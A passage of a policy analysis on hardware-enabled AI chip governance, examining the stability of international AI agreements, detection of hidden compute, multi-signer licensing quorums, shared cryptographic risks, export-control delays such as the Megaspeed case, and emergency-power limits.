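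In their main text, Aarne and Petrie assume that a win is worth at least 1.5 times the status quo, that the first defector has at most a 75% chance of winning, and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. They conclude that both sides would keep the agreement. But defection becomes more attractive as the value of a win rises, so the first assumption should be that a win is worth *at most* 1.5 times the status quo, as in their appendix. Even then, 75% is slightly too high, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, which makes defecting slightly better than the status quo. The appendix gives the correct limit of 74%.

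The next table shows how this limit changes. In the last column, losing is worth half as much as the status quo instead of nothing. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this makes defection more tempting.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below | Same, if losing is worth half the status quo |
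|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 61% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 66% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 44% | 31% |

In the original model, with a win worth 1.5, removing the race's 10% risk lowers the limit only from 74% to 67%, because losing is already as bad as a catastrophe.

The value of winning matters much more. Once the limit falls below 50%, evenly matched rivals would defect even if each could respond instantly. With a 10% risk, this happens when a win is worth more than about 2.2 times the status quo. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would value a win at 2 to 10 times the status quo. Their conclusion therefore depends on states being fairly content with what they have, and they warn that the result is sensitive to the value placed on winning.

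One of their rules is also wrong. They write that no chance of winning can justify defection if p, the risk of catastrophe, is greater than 1/W, where W is the value of a win. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. If a win is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75%, but their rule puts it at 25%. At a 50% risk, a state with a 60% chance of winning would gain by defecting, since 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

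Fear that the other side will defect first makes an agreement more fragile than the limits suggest. With the original values (a win worth 1.5 and a 10% risk) and a 70% chance of winning for the first defector, defecting is worth 0.945, so a state that trusts its rival will not defect. But if the rival defects first, the state gets only 0.405. Defecting first therefore becomes the better choice once the state sees a chance of just over 9% that its rival is about to defect. If detection is so fast that the first defector has only a 55% chance of winning, that threshold rises to about 66%. This is a strong argument for fast verification, and it supports Aarne and Petrie's preference.

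The model is less fair to rulesets, because it compares the payoff from defecting but leaves out how hard defecting is. A state can break a verification-based agreement whenever it likes, but to break a ruleset it must first find a way around the chips' protections that works on thousands of them. If a state that found one had a 90% chance of winning, defection would be worth about 1.2 and the ruleset would fail, but finding one could take years. If a win were worth 2.5, a verification-based agreement would fail almost at once, while the ruleset would last until someone found a way around the protections.

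Verification suits rivals who are fairly content and can watch each other closely. Rivals who would both race if they could might be better off with a ruleset, provided they trusted its security. Few states could be sure it was secure, and a ruleset that failed would restrict one side but not the other. A verification-based agreement would instead fail for everyone at once, which Aarne and Petrie expect would set off a very rapid and dangerous race. They add that fear of such a race might help keep the agreement in place.

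The leading power also has to be willing to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement, racing is worth 1.08 times as much to it as the status quo under the original values, so it would stay out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, which in this example would have to be worth more than 8% of the status quo.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Verification loses its advantage if a state can break the agreement at a site nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous training comes to need less computing, finding hidden chips is the first part of an AI agreement to fail. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown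 owners. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

A site just below that size could do a lot of training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which their treaty bans training. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. A run of 10^26 operations would take them about 117 days, which leaves time for a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to expose it. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Even at the historical rate Scher and colleagues use, a threefold drop each year, a run reaching the same ability would take 39 days after one year of progress and 13 after two.

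Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that verification-based agreements would become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, but they did not think such a rapid gain was plausible at the time. Given the figures, it seems the parties to a treaty would have to reassess that judgment every year. Hidden chips are a problem for rulesets too, since chips made before the treaty would have no guarantee processor to enforce the rules.

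### Choosing an arrangement

The split arrangement fits domestic safety rules best. One legislature can create all the offices, one court system can hear appeals, and inspectors can enter any data center in the country. A government may not need operating licenses at first, because it can fine a company or order a cloud provider to suspend a customer. Ansari finds that domestic rules can already work with cloud providers' own records, identity checks on customers and refusal of service. If the government later requires licenses, they could cover only the largest computing jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that need a current license only for certain computations, such as those above a set size. A hospital's diagnostic system could then keep running during a license dispute.

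Export control is different because the chips are abroad, where the regulator's inspectors and courts have little power. Withholding a license could stop a smuggled chip that nobody can find. The regulator-led arrangement is the quickest to build, and Petrie thinks a firmware version could be ready within a year. A certified third party should do the checking, as CSET recommends. A separate license office would add little if it answered to the same president as the regulator. Foreign owners would still depend on one government's goodwill, so some would buy other chips. Checking locations and refusing further sales to careless buyers would avoid this problem, so an exporting government should try these measures before asking for the power to stop chips.

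For a treaty among rivals, the verification-only arrangement is the better starting point, partly because it can begin sooner. Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, but considers multi-party approval of training runs speculative, with no prototype. Remote shutdown needs more research, and Ansari doubts that many states would accept it. Ansari also cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that those chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, states that began in 2027 would have a working ruleset between about 2032 and 2035. They could use those years to inspect each other's data centers and test the hardware together, and then apply binding rules only to the few kinds of training that could do decisive harm before anyone could respond.

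## When do separate parties act as one, or fail to act?

Separate license offices, verifiers and treaty states protect a chip's owner only if each decides independently and in time. One government may be able to give orders to all of them, or they may all rely on the same company's advice or the same cryptography. They may also wait for one another until it is too late. The evidence comes from export controls and other fields, and most of the remedies below are untested proposals.

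### Orders from one government

American law makes it easy to order a company to stop serving someone, and fairly easy to order it to hand over information. Ordering it to write and sign something new is much harder. But under a licensing scheme, a government may only need to order the company to stop renewing licenses, because the chips stop working without renewals.

One US export rule, General Prohibition 10, can already make separate parties act as one. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that anyone who knows of a violation involving a controlled chip may not take part in any transaction involving that chip, and that the rule covers service providers as well as users. If Commerce told an American license office and an American verifier that a data center in Malaysia had obtained its chips illegally, both would probably have to stop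 serving the data center.

Sanctions can have the same effect. In October 2019 the American software company Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela to comply with an executive order aimed at the country's government. It reversed the decision three weeks later, after the US government gave it permission to continue.

The government can also demand information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training, though President Trump revoked it in 2025. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. Some demands come with a secrecy order, so a verifier might be barred from telling a chip's owner that the government has their records.

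Courts have not settled whether the government can make a chipmaker sign firmware against its will. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act of 1789, to write software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would have accepted the software only with Apple's signature. Apple objected, and the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Also in February 2016, a judge in New York refused to use the same act to make Apple unlock a different iPhone.

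| Order to an American company | Legal basis | Effect on a foreign owner's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stop serving this owner | Export regulations and sanctions | They stop when their licenses run out |
| Hand over records about this owner | Subpoenas, warrants and the CLOUD Act | None that the owner would notice |
| Write and sign firmware that disables the chips | Perhaps the All Writs Act or the Defense Production Act | They stop after the next update |

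A government may not need a formal order, because a company that depends on export licenses has good reason to cooperate with the officials who grant them. In its November announcement, NVIDIA said that it was applying Commerce's new remote-access rules worldwide and that it supported legislation to give those rules a statutory basis.

Officials may also use licenses to bargain for other things. According to press reports summarized by Fudan University, Commerce drafted a rule for buyers who wanted more than 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. It would have required the buyer's government to give security assurances and the buyer to invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that the government wanted leverage over its allies more than it wanted security. The Trump administration withdrew the draft in March 2026. An operating license would give officials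 the same leverage at every renewal.

The best protection is to limit how many signers any one government can command. Suppose a decision needs k of n signatures and one government commands m of the signers. It can force an approval if m is at least k, and block one if m is at least n − k + 1. To prevent both, m must be at most the smaller of k − 1 and n − k. The limit is therefore two signers under a 3-of-5 rule and one under a 2-of-3 or 4-of-5 rule. An American company's foreign subsidiary counts as American, since a court can order the parent to instruct it.

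This count has to cover firmware releases as well as licenses, or the government could act through the chipmaker. Congress could also restrict the orders themselves. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The June 2026 text does not forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch. A ban would help chip owners, though a later Congress could repeal it.

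### When only the chipmaker knows what is feasible

A regulator with its own signing key may still sign whatever the chipmaker drafted. Suppose an agency asks how long a chip needs to answer a landmark server, and the chipmaker replies that honest chips may take 50 milliseconds. If signals travel 200 kilometers per millisecond, a rule allowing a 50-millisecond round trip would accept any chip within 5,000 kilometers of the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, could pass a check from Singapore. The agency would have to make its own measurements to find out whether 12 milliseconds would have been enough.

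Congress faced this problem with the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA, called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). CCIA and other trade groups sent a joint letter urging lawmakers to evaluate the proposals with industry experts and NIST, the federal standards agency, before requiring anything.

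Yet Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA privately told him the measures were feasible. On November 12 he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reported that this goes further than anything NVIDIA has said publicly, and the company did not comment.

Foster's account is one person's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. Both sides may also be right. NVIDIA's engineers may be able to build a location check, while a trade group that speaks for many companies doubts it would work on every chip in every country. But other evidence supports Foster. The Center for AI Safety quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already available.

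The trade associations also wanted proof, before the law took effect, that the technology worked at a global scale. The Center for AI Safety reasonably calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

Foster used to be a particle physicist and has designed computer chips, so he could discuss the details with NVIDIA's engineers, which few other legislators could do. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. Outside engineers have tested location checks on NVIDIA's chips, but they know much less about how its firmware would handle licenses, so Congress would depend even more on the company's answers.

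The best remedy is for the regulator to have engineers who can test the chipmaker's answers. The chipmaker would have to answer in writing, with penalties for false statements, and give chips and confidential documentation to an independent laboratory. The trade groups' proposal to involve NIST could be part of this if the evaluation had a deadline and people outside the industry ran the tests. The regulator could also publish the chipmaker's draft next to the final rule, so that anyone could see how much the regulator had changed it.

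### Causes that reach every signer

A quorum works best when its members fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three signers has a 5% chance each year that someone gains control of its key. If a file needs two signatures, a forger needs two keys, and the chance of getting at least two in a year is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now add a 2% yearly chance of one event that compromises all three, such as a flaw in signing software that they share. The total becomes:

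0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 2.7%

Over a chip's five-year life, the risk rises from 3.6% to 12.8%. Adding signers does little to reduce this risk, as the next table shows using the same illustrative 5% for each signer.

| Signatures required | Yearly risk with no shared cause | With a 1% shared cause | With a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
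| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Halving the risk that three signers share therefore helps more than tripling the number of signers. The same calculation applies to outages under a 2-of-3 rule, because two missing signers are also enough to stop the licenses.

The designers of a scheme could list what each signer depends on, including its government, the maker of its signing devices, its cloud provider and its contractors. They could then apply the limit on governments to every dependency, so that no single one is shared by enough signers to force or block a decision. ICANN's ceremonies would have exceeded this limit, because everyone relied on one manufacturer's signing devices.

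Using different equipment for each signer costs more and may bring in less well-tested products. But if this raised each signer's own annual risk from 5% to 8% and removed the 2% risk from a shared cause, the chance of two or more signers being compromised in a given year would still drop from 2.7% to 1.8%.

### Signers that use the same algorithm

A signature algorithm used by several signers is an especially dangerous single point of failure. Every chip in a licensing scheme would hold the signers' public keys, so an attacker could easily obtain them. If the attacker found a way to work out the algorithm's signing keys from its public keys, they could forge the signature of every signer who used it, however well the signers guarded their keys.

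Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and did not indicate that the signatures on AI chips are affected. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

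Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) had said that eight large technology companies supported the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible. Switching makes sense, but if every signer in a chip scheme moved to the same new algorithm, they would again all be vulnerable if that algorithm were broken.

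Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in commercial use was affected.

NIST has standardized post-quantum signatures based on two kinds of mathematics, lattices and hash functions. Dividing these among three signers does not work well. If two signers use lattices, a break in lattice signatures gives a forger two of the three approvals. Requiring at least one signature of each kind would prevent this, but it would also give the one signer using hash functions a veto.

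It is better for every signer to sign each file with both methods, and for the chip to count the approval only if both signatures are valid, because a forger would then have to break both methods. At common settings, the two signatures together take up about 11 kilobytes, compared with about 100 bytes for the older kind alone. The extra size hardly matters for a policy file, but the newer off-switch design might need two billion licenses a day for a million chips, and their signatures would total about 22 terabytes a day.

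Even two signature methods share a weakness if both sign the same fingerprint of the file. Someone who could create a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint could submit the harmless one for approval, then attach its signatures to the harmful one. The party that drafts the files, often the chipmaker, would be best placed to do this. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used a similar trick to pass as Microsoft software. Each signer could prevent this by using two different fingerprint methods. The chip's fixed startup program would need to support all of these methods from the beginning, because nobody can add them later.

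### Waiting for someone else

When several offices share responsibility for a case, each can assume that another is handling it. One possible example is the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore suspected of sending NVIDIA chips to China. Commerce Department investigators began looking into the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). NVIDIA's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, and the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. This account comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times.

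*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the same reporting in November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* adds that Commerce reportedly delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although the Treasury secretary and others pressed it to act. Commerce blacklisted the company on November 23, 2026, and says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges are public. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported on November 17 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, but Public Trust Tracker, updated two weeks later, says the department has not confirmed one.

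Improper influence or an ordinary handover between departments may have caused the delay. Either way, at least 14 months passed between the lawyer's call and the blacklisting. According to US authorities, NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but that did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. Under a scheme with automatic renewal every 6.8 days, those chips would have received more than 60 new licenses over the 14 months.

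Congress and Commerce have also waited for each other. In March 2026, the lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act asked Commerce to begin some of the bill's anti-smuggling measures before it became law, according to Senator Cotton's office (2026). In early December, the law still did not require location checks.

One office should therefore be responsible for each case until another accepts it in writing, and the scheme should state what happens if nobody decides. For example, after 60 days without a decision, the owner could keep the licenses for its existing chips but not get licenses for more. That would limit the harm from a smuggler without shutting down an honest company because officials were slow.

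Needing approval from several offices can also delay repairs. If five offices review a security fix and each has a 90% chance of answering within a week, all five will answer in time in only 59% of cases, but at least four will in 92% and at least three in 99%. If the offices review the fix one after another, five weeks can pass even when each meets its deadline. The offices should review fixes at the same time, and a repair that only restores the existing rules should need fewer approvals than a change to the rules.

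### Emergencies that do not end

Emergency rules let fewer people act faster, and those people may have little reason to give up the power afterwards. American export controls are an example. When the statute behind them lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep them in force. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a new statute in August 2018. Most people in government wanted the controls to continue, so nobody had much reason to end the emergency.

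A time limit offers little protection if the person using the power can extend it. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner, but the president can veto its decision, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but they failed to override his veto.

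South Africa's constitution has a better rule. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and each later one needs 60% of the members. Chips could apply a similar rule to emergency orders. For example, three of five signers could suspend a group of licenses for 30 days, four could extend the suspension once, and any further extension would need all five.

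The signers could get around this by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. The chip should therefore count the emergency days in a year and refuse orders that go over the limit. A real emergency might last longer than that, but by then a legislature would have had time to change the permanent rules.

### A state that escapes the rules

Under a treaty, a veto over rule changes protects each state, but it can also protect a state that cheats. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to free a very large number of its chips from the shared rules. If that state can also block changes by withholding its signature, it may become the only one the rules do not bind.

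Suppose that three states must all approve any change, and one has escaped the controls on its chips. The other two discover this and propose a repair, but the cheating state refuses to sign it. If the current update expires, the two honest states' chips lock down while the cheat's keep running. If they extend the old rules instead, their own research stays restricted and the cheat pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie warn that the honest states might then take drastic action to stop it, and that the mere possibility could lead important states to reject such an agreement.

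The baseline ruleset that Aarne and Petrie propose could keep hospitals and businesses running during a lockdown, for example by always allowing workloads already approved as safe and small clusters with slow connections. It would not help the honest states catch up in frontier research.

A stronger remedy is for all three states to sign in advance a release that removes the restrictions from every chip. The chips would accept the release only after any two of the states activated it. A state that cheated could no longer hold the others to rules it had escaped, so it would have less to gain from cheating. But two states could also activate the release without good reason and end the agreement, and a thief could do the same with only two states' keys.

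This doesn't work for a treaty between just two states. Either state might cheat, so each would have to be able to activate the release without the other, and then neither would be bound. For an agreement between only the United States and China, this is another reason to prefer verification without built-in rules.

### The case for a single body

These delays and vetoes suggest that one accountable body might be safer than several that can blame each other. Britain once divided responsibility for its banks among the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority. After depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in September 2007, a parliamentary committee criticized the lack of clear leadership among the three. The government later abolished the Financial Services Authority and moved supervision of banks' soundness to the Bank of England.

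Several bodies can also each be less careful than a single body would be, because each expects the others to catch its mistakes. Suppose a single verifier misses 10% of diverted chips. Three verifiers that each miss 50% because they rely on one another will together miss 0.5³ = 12.5%, even if their mistakes are independent. The three will catch more than the single verifier only if each misses less than about 46%.

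But a single body is easier to capture, and one order is enough to control it. It may hide its own mistakes, and its other goals may conflict with safety. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after critics had complained for years that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The better argument for a single body is that it would have a duty to act. One office could keep the list of open cases, demand repairs and answer to the legislature for any delay. Other parties could still have to approve any decision to stop chips or change the rules. In the Megaspeed case, such an office might have had to explain after 60 days why nobody had decided anything.

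A single office works well only if the people it affects can hold it to account. Chip owners in the same country can sue, complain to their representatives and vote out the government. The owner of a data center in Malaysia has few of these options against an American agency, so a single American office would be accountable mainly to people other than those whose chips it stopped.
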